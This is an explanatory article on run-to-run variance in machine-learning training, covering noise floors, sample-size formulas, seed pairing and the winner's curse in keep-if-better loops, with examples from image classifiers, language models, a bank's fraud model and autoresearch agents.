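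A run's errors on different photographs are approximately independent. Once you know how often runs miss each photograph, knowing that a run got one wrong barely helps predict whether it got another wrong. For one pair of photographs, 36.2% of runs got the first right and 60.7% got the second right. If the errors were fully independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did. Of the roughly 50 million possible pairs, only five deviated from the expected figure by more than two percentage points.

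Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon_i$ of all runs get item $i$ wrong. If errors are independent, a model's score on $n$ items behaves like the average of $n$ separate coin flips, each with its own bias, and the variance of the score is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

For Jordan's classifier this predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149.

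The disagreement between runs gives the same prediction without thousands of models. Two runs differ on item $i$, one right and the other wrong, with probability $2\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$. If $d$ is the average of this over all the items, then

$$\text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}}$$

In the experiments by Summers and Dinneen, pairs of models disagreed on about 10.7% of 10,000 photographs. The formula predicts a spread in accuracy of the square root of 0.107/20,000, or 0.23 percentage points, and they observed 0.21 to 0.26. The prediction is slightly too high, because the 10.7% includes photographs that both models got wrong in different ways, which don't affect accuracy. Even so, the finite size of the test set seems to explain most of the spread.

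Subtracting the predicted variance from the measured variance gives an estimate of how much the models truly differ. For CIFAR-10, Jordan estimates that this true variation has a standard deviation of 0.033 points, less than a quarter of the spread on the test set.

The bank can do the same calculation. Suppose its test set has 200 stolen-card messages, and two runs differ on average in whether they get the answer right on 20% of them. The formula gives a standard deviation of 2.2 points from the test set alone. The measured noise floor was 3.1 points, so the estimated true difference between runs is the square root of 3.1² − 2.2², or about 2.1 points. This estimate is very rough because it is based on only five runs.

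The remedy for this variation depends on its cause. If errors are independent, a test set four times as large halves the noise with no extra training, but if the models truly differ, only more runs will help. Jordan suggests that a single run per recipe can be enough when all runs produce models of the same underlying quality. That holds for someone who only wants a good model, but a team comparing two recipes on an ordinary test set still sees the full noise in its scores, whatever the cause.

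The error bar that papers usually print estimates how much one model's score would change with new test items, not how much runs differ. For accuracy $p$ on $n$ items, it is the square root of $p(1-p)/n$. For Jordan's classifier this is 0.23 points, well above the 0.15-point spread between runs, because most photographs are easy or hard for every run. Independent errors cannot produce a spread larger than this error bar, so a spread between runs that clearly exceeds it is a sign of real differences between models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports, for example, that fine-tuning with different seeds produced a spread about twice as large as the usual error bar.

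### When the models really differ

Jordan's result depends on training the classifier to the end. After four epochs instead of 64, the standard deviation across runs was 0.56 points, while independent errors would produce only 0.22, so most of the spread came from real differences in quality. Doubling the best learning rate raised the standard deviation only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated variance in true quality rose fivefold.

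Differences in accuracy between fine-tuning runs can come mostly from luck or mostly from real differences in quality. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The smaller model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points across runs, but the standard deviation of its true quality was only about 0.21 points. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. Choosing the run with the highest accuracy would therefore mostly select for luck with the smaller model, but would find a better run with the larger one.

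Real differences also appeared when Jordan tested finished models on unfamiliar kinds of pictures. The experiment trained 1,000 ImageNet classifiers and used the same subtraction to estimate how much they truly differed on each test set:

| Test set | True standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet test photographs | 0.034 points |
| New photographs collected to match them | 0.071 points |
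| Everyday objects in unusual settings (ObjectNet) | 0.179 points |
| Artistic renditions (ImageNet-R) | 0.181 points |
| Sketches (ImageNet-Sketch) | 0.257 points |

The runs are nearly interchangeable on pictures like those they trained on, but clearly less so on sketches. Among 50 runs, the best and worst typically differ by more than one point in true accuracy on sketches. A run's score on the standard photographs is almost no help in predicting its rank on other test sets. The only strong correlation was between scores on sketches and on artistic renditions, which also include many drawings. A team that expects its model to meet new conditions therefore has to measure the noise floor under those conditions, since runs with equal scores on the familiar test set may perform differently there.

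Averages can also hide differences between subgroups, but comparing subgroups requires taking the test set into account. In *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers ten times each. Overall accuracy barely varied between runs, but accuracy on single categories varied much more. For one network, the largest standard deviation for a category was 4 times the overall one on CIFAR-10, and 23 times on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories. They also trained a network to recognise an attribute in photographs of celebrities. The standard deviation of accuracy for older people was up to 3.3 times the overall figure. The rate at which the network missed the attribute varied up to 4.6 times as much for men as it did overall.

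Zhuang and colleagues conclude that randomness in training disproportionately affects underrepresented groups. But independent errors would produce some of this effect in any small group. Each CIFAR-10 category has a tenth of the test photographs, which alone makes the standard deviation of its accuracy about 3 times that of overall accuracy. Each CIFAR-100 category has a hundredth, which makes it 10 times as large. The largest of the 100 estimated standard deviations will be higher still, because each estimate is rough.

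The celebrity data allow a similar check. If the test photographs have the same mix as the training photographs, men make up about 1 in 17 of the people with the attribute. That small share would make the miss rate for men vary 4.2 times as much as the overall rate, close to the observed 4.6. For older people's accuracy, the expected factor is 2.1 but the observed factor is 3.3, so group size accounts for less of the extra variation. These calculations assume that runs disagree equally often on every group, which may not be true.

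Results from a small test group therefore don't show whether people in that group would get a noticeably worse model after an unlucky run. The team can apply the disagreement formula to each group separately, or collect more test examples for the groups that concern it. Until it does, it can't tell whether a swing of several points in a small group is harmless or real. Jordan's results on sketches are stronger evidence of hidden differences, because those differences remain after the subtraction.

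### Language model pretraining

Repeated pretraining runs of language models are rarer because they are expensive. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest public collection, which has ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Runs of the same size differ only in their starting weights and in how documents are assigned to batches.

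Average performance was mostly stable. The runs of a given size reached similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests and went through similar phases of learning at similar times. Their individual answers were much less stable. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that two random guessers would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

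By the end of training, kappa was about 0.5 on two science benchmarks. If a question has four equally popular options, two runs agree by chance 25% of the time, so a kappa of 0.5 means they give the same answer to 62.5% of questions and different answers to the rest. Their total scores are close despite these differences.

Two of the 50 runs stood out, both among the ten largest models and both with spikes in their training loss. Van der Wal and colleagues flagged runs whose accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. With only ten runs, this rule can miss bad runs, because they inflate the standard deviation. If eight runs had equal scores and two were equally bad, the bad ones would be only 1.9 standard deviations from the average, however low their scores were. Checking the loss curve for spikes avoids this problem.

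Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, a common scale for academic comparisons of architectures. Changing only the random draws moved accuracy on some benchmarks by 2 to 4 points, as much as the gains such comparisons often report. Accuracy still varied when the data stayed fixed and only the starting weights changed.

Much of this could come from the benchmarks. If two runs disagree on 40% of a test with 1,000 questions, the formula gives a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and eight runs would typically span about 4 points. HellaSwag, a benchmark with about 10,000 questions, was relatively stable in these experiments, as the formula predicts. Allen-Zhu adds that models of this size can only guess on some reasoning tasks, and differences between guessing models are mostly noise. Allen-Zhu proposes instead comparing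 architectures on artificial tasks that small models can learn and that have unlimited test questions.

The same set of runs can also give a fairly clear result on one measure but not on another. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether a language model benefits from a first stage of training on an artificial language, comparing runs with and without that stage for three seeds. The average gain on ordinary tasks was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. On a grammar test, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, and the models without the extra stage differed from one another by up to 1.6 points.

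### Reinforcement learning

Runs may differ more in reinforcement learning, because the model trains on answers that it has drawn at random. The measurement that used the most compute is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They ran their training recipe three times on a model with 8 billion weights, using up to 16,000 GPU-hours per run. For each run, they fitted a curve to the model's success rate on 1,000 held-out mathematics problems and estimated the ceiling that the curve was approaching. The estimated ceiling varied by about ±2 percentage points.

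Khatri and colleagues used this margin to judge changes to the recipe. In an earlier experiment, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer had raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, a gain much larger than the margin. Removing single components from the finished recipe usually left the ceiling about the same. But the margin comes from the finished recipe, which they had designed to be stable, and earlier versions may have varied more.

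The table below includes smaller checks reported in several papers from 2026. The 9-billion-weight model comes from *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning*, the 7-billion-weight model from *PRIOR*, and the two mathematics models from *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*. *MLToolBench* trained the agent that develops machine learning software, and *SD-Search* trained the agent that answers questions by searching.

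| Model and task | Runs | Score | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, questions about images | 3 | Average of 14 benchmarks | 0.32 |
| 7B, questions about images | 3 for each of two starting models | All questions from 5 benchmarks | 0.19 and 1.08 |
| 4B, mathematics | 3 | Average over benchmarks | 0.20 |
| 0.6B, mathematics | 3 | Average over benchmarks | 0.90 |
| 35B, machine learning development | 3 | Success rate | 1.0 |
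| 3B, search | 5 | Average over benchmarks | 0.8 |

Typical values are between 0.2 and 1 point, no higher than in many pretraining experiments. These figures probably understate the noise a team would see in practice. Most are based on scores averaged over several benchmarks, so random differences on individual benchmarks partly cancel. The runs also usually start from a shared checkpoint, so the figures leave out variation from earlier training stages.

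Three runs are also too few to trust a low standard deviation. The 4B mathematics model's average score across four benchmarks had a standard deviation of 0.20 points, but the figure was 5.10 on AIME, a competition test with 30 problems, and between 1 and 3.2 on the other three. If the average weights the benchmarks equally and their scores vary independently, its standard deviation should be about 1.6 points. The measured 0.20 would then mean that random highs and lows on different tests happened to cancel in these three runs. For the 0.6B model, the same calculation gives 0.8 points, close to the measured 0.90.

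The small number of problems on AIME can explain its large spread. Each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points, and if two runs differ on 5 of them, the disagreement formula gives a standard deviation of about 5 points. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a practical consequence of small tests, a ranking of models that changed when the test grew from 36 samples to 500.

Drawing many answers to each problem reduces sampling noise but does not reduce the differences that come from training. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) drew 256 answers per AIME problem from each of three models trained with a standard method. The average share of correct answers was 8.4%, 7.6% and 8.7%, and the share of problems with at least one correct answer ranged from 43.3% to 47.8%.

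The noise floor may also depend on the model that reinforcement learning starts from. In *PRIOR*, two versions of the same model, fine-tuned on different data, went through the same reinforcement learning. The standard deviation over three runs was 0.19 points for one and 1.08 for the other. If the two were equally noisy, standard deviations this far apart would occur about 6% of the time, so the difference is suggestive but not established. The evidence that reinforcement learning is noisier than ordinary fine-tuning is weaker still. *SD-Search* describes its fine-tuned comparison model as slightly more stable, but the standard deviations, 0.7 and 0.8 points over five runs each, are too close to show a real difference.

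Behaviour can vary between runs much more than accuracy does. *Why2Speak* (2026) examined how much a model's actions depend on its written reasoning. Three runs that rewarded accuracy gave effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each effect was statistically significant within its run, yet the direction changed with the seed. A significance test on one model accounts for chance in the test items, but not for variation between runs of the same recipe. A team that wants to repair a behaviour therefore needs to measure the noise floor of that behaviour, even if accuracy is stable.

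## Deciding whether one change helped

In August 2026, Kirouane and Petrocheilos described in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* how they had fine-tuned a language model with 36 billion weights to reason in Greek. Their best version scored 76.5% on a Greek reasoning test, slightly below the 77.2% of the model they had started from. They blamed the training data, and over several weeks they built five more datasets to fix it. None of them did. Eventually they trained one version three times, changing only the seed:

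| Seed | Average score | Score on logic questions | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The best and worst runs were 7.7 points apart. The test questions stayed the same and each model always gave its most probable answer, so the spread came from training. Every effect of data or recipe that Kirouane and Petrocheilos had been interpreting was smaller than this spread, so they dropped five conclusions they had already written down. They advise measuring the spread before comparing any changes.

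### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a team trains the old and new recipes $n$ times each, then compares their average scores. If both recipes have a noise floor of $\sigma$, the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$, known as its standard error.

Even if the change does nothing, the difference will rarely be exactly zero. To keep false alarms to 5%, the team counts a difference as real only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors in either direction. It also wants a good chance of noticing a change that works. A change with a true effect of $\Delta$ will pass the threshold 90% of the time if $\Delta$ is another 1.28 standard errors above it. So $\Delta$ has to be at least 1.96 + 1.28 = 3.24 standard errors, and solving for $n$ gives

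$$n \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

where $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 and $z_\beta$ is 1.28. The measured noise floor in the Greek experiment was 4.4 points. The largest effect that Kirouane and Petrocheilos had seen was 6.3 points, which gives 2 × (3.24 × 4.4 / 6.3)², or about 11 runs per recipe. An effect of 3.2 points would need about 40. They could not afford either.

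What matters is the size of the effect relative to the noise floor:

| True effect | Runs per recipe, roughly |
|---|---|
| 3 noise floors | 3 |
| 2 noise floors | 6 |
| 1 noise floor | 21 |
| Half a noise floor | 84 |

The formula treats $\sigma$ as known. A team that estimates it from the same few runs should add about one run per recipe.

In the earlier example, the bank's score on stolen-card messages rose from 70% to 78% after one retraining. With a noise floor of 3.1 points and one run of each recipe, the standard error is 4.4 points, so the 95% interval for the effect runs from −0.6 to 16.6. That interval is too wide to show whether the retraining helped. The formula gives four runs per recipe to detect a true effect of 8 points, or five with the extra run.

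The bank can therefore proceed as follows:

1. Before training, write down the measure, the smallest improvement worth having and the number of runs.
2. Train both recipes that many times, varying every source of chance.
3. Subtract the old average from the new one, and work out the standard error from the spread within each group.
4. Judge the change by the whole interval, including how small the effect could be.

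The old recipe's five runs averaged 70%. Suppose five runs with the 300 new messages score 78, 74, 77, 71 and 75, an average of 75. The standard error of the difference is 1.8 points. With so few runs, the 95% interval uses a multiplier of 2.3 instead of 1.96, which gives a range of 0.7 to 9.3 points. The messages probably help, but the best estimate of the gain has fallen from 8 points to 5, so some of the original gain was probably luck. The bank should also train all the runs it planned. If it stopped as soon as the result looked good, it would get more false alarms than the 5% it had allowed for.

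With too few runs, failing to find an effect is also uninformative. Kirouane and Petrocheilos tested whether it helps to select training examples by the quality of their written reasoning. One run on the 15,607 best examples scored 69.5, and one on the same number of random examples scored 69.0. They conclude that selection "does nothing". But if the noise floor was again 4.4 points, the 95% interval for the effect runs from about −12 to +13 points, so the experiment could not have ruled out the gain of more than 2 points that they had predicted.

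### When the noise floor is uncertain

The estimate of the noise floor in the Greek experiment comes from only three runs. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for its true value runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points. Three runs per recipe would be enough to detect a 6.3-point effect if the true value is at the lower end of that interval, but it would take about 400 if it is at the upper end.

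The bank's five runs put the noise floor between 1.8 and 8.9 points, so detecting an 8-point effect might take anywhere from 2 to 26 runs per recipe. Combining the spread of the old runs with that of the new ones gives a better estimate, provided the change hasn't altered the noise floor. With five runs of each, the true noise floor probably lies between 0.7 and 1.9 times the combined estimate.

The scores may also not be normally distributed. Two of the three Greek runs were 0.2 points apart and the third was far below them, which looks more like an occasional failure than even scatter. The low run did worse on logic and left out the requested final line in 41% of its answers. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest that about one run in three fails like this, but one failure in three runs is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 1% to 91%.

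If some runs collapse, the difference between two recipes' average scores combines the change's effect on how often runs collapse with its effect on the runs that don't. A few successful runs of each recipe may be enough to measure the second effect, because their scores lie close together. Comparing collapse rates takes many more runs. It would take about 140 per recipe to show that a change halves the rate from one in three to one in six.

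Looking for the cause of the collapse is usually more practical. In one pair of runs that differed only by seed, the model labelled 84.7% of true statements "true" in the first run but only 17.3% in the second, because it answered "unknown" more often. Results on the other two labels hardly changed. An average score would have hidden this pattern, which gives the team something specific to look for in the training data or the scoring.

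### Sampling error and training variance

The error bar that papers usually report, which Kirouane and Petrocheilos put at ±3.4 points for a test of this size, would not have shown them how much scores vary between training runs. It covers only sampling error, which comes from the choice of test questions. Training variance, the variation between runs, gives a single score a margin of about ±8.6 points when the noise floor is 4.4 points.

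Papers often report only sampling error, mainly because of cost. A researcher can compute it in seconds from one finished model's answers, while measuring training variance means paying to train the model again. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, for example, covers twelve main combinations of model size and training data but repeats only one of them with new seeds. Its experiments on models with 3 billion weights had already used more than a trillion tokens. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough*, Liu and Wu (2026) used three seeds to train a 7-billion-weight model that answers questions about images, but only one seed at 13 billion weights, also because of cost.

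Sampling a model's answers adds further noise to its scores. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine trained models 20 times each on mathematics problems, changing only the seed for generating answers, and found that the scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. A team comparing two training recipes can average away most of this noise by generating many answers per question, without retraining.

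Large training variance also occurs outside the Greek model. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports fine-tuning results from five seeds on a range of language tasks. On three of the tasks, accuracy had a variance between 12 and 18, which is a noise floor of 3.5 to 4.3 points. With a noise floor of 4.3 points, detecting a 2-point improvement would take almost 100 runs per recipe. The study also tested the popular belief that 42 is a lucky seed, and found no seed that did consistently better across tasks.

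### Pairing runs by seed

A team can sometimes reduce the noise without more training by giving both recipes the same seeds. It trains the old and new recipes with seed 1, then both with seed 2, and so on, and looks at the difference within each pair. If seed 1 is lucky for both recipes, the luck cancels. How much cancels depends on $\rho$, the correlation between the two scores across seeds:

$$\text{variance of the difference within a pair} = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

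When $\rho$ is zero, the variance is the same as for unpaired runs. When $\rho$ is 0.9, the variance is a tenth as large, so the team needs about a tenth as many runs. If $\rho$ is negative, pairing is worse than using separate seeds.

Pairing can work very well in simulations. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, simulated an economy in which a government learns a tax policy, and compared versions with and without a basic income. Over 22 seeds, the correlation between the two versions ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, depending on the government's objective and the outcome measured. For one objective, basic income lowered a standard index of wealth inequality by 0.039. The 95% interval for this change was −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing and −0.097 to +0.018 without it, so only the paired interval excluded zero. Sharma tentatively suggests that each seed leads the government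 towards one of a few distinct kinds of tax policy, and that adding a basic income only adjusts the policy within that kind.

Sharing seeds often cancels less of the variation in neural network training. For example, adding the bank's 300 extra messages would reshuffle all the old ones even with the same seed. Even if the random draws stay identical, instability can push $\rho$ towards zero when the change takes effect from the first step. In Summers and Dinneen's image classifiers, changing one bit of one weight while fixing everything else gave a standard deviation of 0.21 points, compared with 0.26 when every source of chance varied. About 65% of the variance therefore remained between runs that shared all their seeds, which would put $\rho$ at roughly 0.35. Both standard deviations are rough estimates, so the true value of $\rho$ could be close to zero or above a half. A real change to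 the recipe disturbs training much more than changing one bit does, and would probably leave even less correlation.

Three pairs are also too few to show whether pairing is working. The published scores of the three pairs in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining* give a correlation of about 0.1 on HellaSwag, 1.0 on LAMBADA (a test of predicting the last word of a passage) and −0.6 on a measure of how well the model retrieves a list from earlier in the text. With only three pairs, one would expect correlations to differ this much by chance.

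Pairing is more promising when the change comes late in training. Two post-training recipes can start from the same base model, so both results share the random variation from that model's training. A team with several base models can apply both recipes to each one and compare the results within each pair. In Yang and Park's experiments, the base model usually affected results much more than the fine-tuning seed did, so pairing would remove a large source of noise.

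When $\rho$ is zero, pairing leaves the variance unchanged but makes a small test less sensitive, so Sharma's statement that pairing loses nothing in this case is true only of the variance. Three pairs provide only three differences from which to estimate the noise, so the usual t-test requires a difference of 4.3 standard errors, against 2.8 when it treats the same six runs as separate.

Some tests cannot give a positive result with only three pairs. Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, recommends a sign-flip test, which relies on the fact that if the change does nothing, each difference was equally likely to have had the opposite sign. The test tries every combination of signs and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed one. Three differences have only eight combinations, and the observed combination and the one with every sign reversed always count,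 so the p-value can't fall below 2/8, or 0.25. Du applied the test to small image and text classifiers and got p-values of 0.24 or more every time. They could fall slightly below 0.25 because Du's version drew signs at random instead of trying every combination.

The test would have given the same result for an improvement of 50 points, so it can't show whether these changes helped. Du presents the result as a sensible guard against overclaiming, and expects the method to detect moderate effects with five or more pairs. At the 5% threshold it needs at least six, because the smallest p-value possible with five pairs is 2/32, or 0.063.

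Du also checked for false alarms by comparing two versions with the same recipe and the same seeds. Their scores were identical every time. Any program that repeats its calculations exactly will pass this check, whatever its noise floor. A useful check compares two groups of runs that share a recipe but have different seeds.

### How the recommended practice developed

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) traces advice on comparing learning algorithms to work by Dietterich in 1998, which dealt with random variation in the data a researcher has. In 2005, Hothorn and colleagues proposed a framework that covered every source of random variation. By 2021, though, accepted good practice in deep learning was to repeat training with a few different starting weights.

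Bouthillier and colleagues tested that practice on five tasks, including image classification and the analysis of short texts. They varied one source of chance at a time, with 200 runs for each. Drawing a new sample of the data produced the most variance. New starting weights generally produced less than half as much, about the same as a new data order or a repeat of the automatic search for good training settings.

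Their main argument is that runs which share a source of chance also share its luck. If any two runs of a recipe have a correlation of $r$, the variance of the average over $k$ runs is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\, r\,\sigma^2$$

More runs shrink the first term, but the second approaches $r\sigma^2$. With $r$ at 0.5, even an unlimited number of runs gives an average no more precise than that of two independent runs. Bouthillier and colleagues got about this precision by varying only the starting weights, on the task where that practice worked best. Varying everything except the search for settings did better, matching the precision of between 2 and 100 independent runs depending on the task. It took 21 hours of computing, compared with 1,070 for repeating everything, including the search.

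They also compared rules for deciding whether a new method is better, using simulated scores with the noise they had measured:

| Rule | False alarms | Real improvements missed |
|---|---|---|
| One run each, gain above a fixed margin | About 10% | About 75% |
| Average of 50 runs each, same margin | Under 5% | About 90% |
| New method beats old one often enough, 50 runs each | About 5% | About 30% |

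The margin in the first two rows was about two noise floors, the typical gain in published papers. This is why 50 runs missed more improvements than one. If the real gain is one noise floor, the average over many runs will be close to one and usually falls short of the margin, whereas a single pair of runs sometimes reaches it by luck. The margin has to shrink as the number of runs grows, as it does when a team bases it on the standard error.

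Under the rule in the last row, the team pairs runs of the new method with runs of the old one and calculates the share of pairs that the new method wins. Bouthillier and colleagues accept the new method if the 95% interval for this share lies entirely above 0.5 and its upper end is above 0.75. With normally distributed scores, winning 75% of the time corresponds to a gain of about 0.95 noise floors. They chose 0.75 because it separated noise from published improvements on their five tasks. The threshold is therefore a convention, and a team repairing a dangerous flaw may care about much smaller gains. The simulation assumed normally distributed scores, so it is a poor guide for training recipes that sometimes collapse.

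The advice to vary as much as possible has held up, but what a team should vary depends on the conclusion it wants to draw. The bank wants to know whether these 300 messages help when the rest of its data stays the same, so it needs new starting weights and a new data order for each run. If it wants to know whether messages of this kind help in general, it should also draw a different 300 for each run.

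### Seeds that leave the data order unchanged

A team can try to vary every source of randomness and fail because the seed doesn't set every random number generator. Liu and Wu found this problem in their own experiments on images and text. They trained with seeds 1, 2 and 3, which controlled the starting weights and dropout but not the training library's data shuffling, so all three runs went through 665,000 examples in the same order.

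Liu and Wu disclose the problem and describe their standard deviations (0.1 to 1.1 points on the accuracy benchmarks) as lower bounds. They expect the true figures to be only modestly larger. That may be right, but the results of experiments that separated starting weights from data order are too inconsistent to tell. The shared data order also affects the averages. If it happened to suit one design, all three of that design's runs benefited, and averaging them did not remove the advantage.

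The fix is one line that calls the library's function for setting every seed just before training starts. The error would have been caught by recording which examples are in the first few batches and a fingerprint of the starting weights, then checking that both differ between any two seeds.

### Getting an answer from fewer runs

A team that can't do many runs can look for a measure with a higher ratio of effect to noise, which reduces the number of runs needed. The loss is often a good candidate. If a change raises the probability of the right answer from 30% to 45%, the loss falls, but accuracy stays the same until the right answer becomes the most probable. In the 300-million-weight language model from *Pre-training under infinite compute*, the loss had a noise floor of 0.0082, so four runs per recipe would be enough to detect an improvement of 0.02.

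A change's effect on a loss can be less consistent across seeds than its effect on accuracy. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining*, the extra training stage raised accuracy on HellaSwag by 3.6, 3.4 and 2.7 points with the three seeds, and on LAMBADA by 3.1, 3.3 and 2.8. The retrieval measure, a kind of loss, changed by −0.073, +0.014 and −0.040, so it got worse with one seed. Even a steady loss can fail to reflect the behaviour that matters, as it did for the base models that Yang and Park trained.

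Kirouane and Petrocheilos got their clearest results by measuring behaviour directly. The original model never reasoned in Greek on 1,000 Greek questions, and after fine-tuning it nearly always did, with all three seeds. The length of the written reasoning is better evidence, because the first measure was at its ceiling and had little room to vary. The reasoning was 132, 148 and 152 words long in the three runs, compared with about 1,000 words for the original model. That change was roughly 80 times the noise floor, so one run would have been enough to detect it.

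Other behaviours are much less steady. The share of answers without the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41% in the same three runs. A team that measures several behaviours should choose its main measure before it sees the results. Otherwise it can pick one that happened to change.

Making the change bigger helps even more, because the number of runs needed falls with the square of the effect. If the bank first tries 3,000 new messages instead of 300 and the effect triples, it needs about a ninth as many runs. Once it knows that the messages work, it can look for the smallest number that is still useful. However, the larger set may have side effects that a smaller one doesn't, or the effect may level off long before it triples.

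A team can also use runs it has already made for other purposes as evidence. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had trained 15 versions of their model over the project. The six that learned only from examples with written reasoning had an average accuracy of 73.6, and the nine that also went through a second phase, which included ordinary conversations, averaged 66.7. Only about four of the 5,005 ways to divide 15 runs into groups of six and nine give a gap this large, so the p-value is 0.0008. This was the only effect on accuracy that they still considered real after measuring the noise.

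This comparison is weakened because the two groups of runs also used different versions of the dataset in different proportions. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos compared only runs that shared a dataset version, 16 arrangements were possible and the actual one ranked second, giving a p-value of 0.125. The second phase may well be harmful, but the dataset versions could explain part of the gap. Using every dataset version with both recipes would have given a clearer answer with the same number of runs.

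## Keeping or rejecting changes over many rounds

A team that improves a model over months usually decides on each change with the keep-if-better rule. The team trains a model with the changed recipe, keeps the change if the model scores better than the incumbent (the current best version), and discards it otherwise. A single decision is unreliable, as the bank's first retraining showed. Over many rounds the errors also build up, because a change that passed by luck stays in the recipe and later changes are compared with its lucky score.

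AI agents now run this loop without people. The standard example is *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), a program that Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, released in March 2026. An agent edits the file that defines a small language model and its training, trains the model for five minutes on one GPU, and checks the loss on held-out text. It keeps the edit if the loss fell, discards it if not, and starts again, running about 100 experiments in a night. Because the five minutes are measured by the clock, a GPU that happens to run slowly completes fewer training steps, which adds another source of random variation.

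### A hundred useless changes

Suppose none of the night's 100 changes has any effect. Each run is then one more draw from the same distribution, and the agent keeps a change whenever its score beats the best one so far. The first change has a 1/2 chance of beating the original run, the second has a 1/3 chance of beating both earlier runs, and change number k has a 1/(k + 1) chance of beating all the runs before it. These chances add up to 4.2 over the 100 changes, so the agent will typically record about four improvements. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of the 101 scores will be on average 2.5 noise floors above the recipe's true level.

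| Useless changes tried | Changes kept, on average | Apparent gain, in noise floors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| 700 | 6.1 | 3.1 |

With the bank's noise floor of 3.1 points, testing 100 useless changes would lift the recorded score from 70% to about 78%. If the team then retrained its final recipe, it should expect a score of 70%. This upward bias in the score of a candidate selected for its high score is called the winner's curse.

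The shape of the progress curve doesn't show whether the gains came from luck. Most lucky records come early, so the curve rises quickly and then flattens, much as it would if the agent had found the good ideas first and was running out of them.

### Measuring the incumbent again

The bias arises because each new run is compared with an old score that was kept partly because it was lucky. The team can avoid this by retraining the incumbent with a new seed in every round, so that its score stops drifting upwards. But a useless change then passes half the time in every round, so the recipe picks up about 50 of them over 100 rounds. Each appears to gain 1.1 noise floors on average, or 3.5 points for the bank. The 50 reported gains would add up to 175 points, although the maximum score is 100.

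Slightly harmful changes are a bigger problem. Suppose each one lowers the true score by a fifth of a noise floor. If the agent reruns the incumbent every round, 44 of the 100 changes still pass, and the recipe's true score falls by about nine noise floors. If the agent instead compares each change with the best recorded score, fewer than 4.2 pass on average, and the loss stays below one noise floor.

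A lucky record therefore blocks good changes as well as bad ones. Once the record is 2.5 noise floors above the recipe's true level, a change that really gains one noise floor has a 7% chance of beating it, compared with a 76% chance of beating a fresh run of the incumbent recipe. Hu and Tang call this effect lock-in in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026).

A better baseline is the average of several new runs of the incumbent, excluding the run that led to its adoption. The team can reuse these runs for every comparison until the incumbent changes, which spreads out the extra compute. Even if the team knew the incumbent's average exactly, a change with no effect would still beat it half the time, so the team also needs to set a minimum gain for accepting a change.

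### Luck and real gains in autoresearch

Karpathy published a plot of one session's progress, and a commenter on Hacker News pointed out that the last improvement the agent kept was labeled "random seed 42 -> 137". The agent had run the same recipe with a different seed, and it kept the change because the new run had a lower loss.

Running the file again would probably not have exposed this, since the same seed on the same machine gives nearly the same result. The lower loss is real for that one model, which is enough for someone who only wants to use it. But the lucky gain depends on one combination of seed and recipe, so the next edit can erase it, and that edit still has to beat the lucky score. In another session, seed 137 brought no benefit.

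The same project also produced gains that luck can't plausibly explain. Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that an agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that improved training. If the agent always compared with its best recorded score, 700 useless changes would have produced only about six apparent improvements, give or take two or three, so 20 is far too many for chance. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) also describes the gains as additive. This is weak evidence if it refers to the log, because each recorded gain starts from the previous record, so the gains add up to the total even when they are all luck.

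Retraining at a different size provides better evidence still. The agent had worked on a 12-layer model, and Karpathy applied its changes to a 24-layer one. nanochat's *Leaderboard* tracks how long eight GPUs need to train a model that matches GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on a combination of 22 tests called CORE. The 20 changes cut the time from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or 11%. Karpathy trained both versions several times:

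| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 7 | 5 |
| Training tokens per weight | 9.5 | 8.7 |
| Average CORE score (GPT-2: 0.2565) | 0.2571 | 0.2690 |
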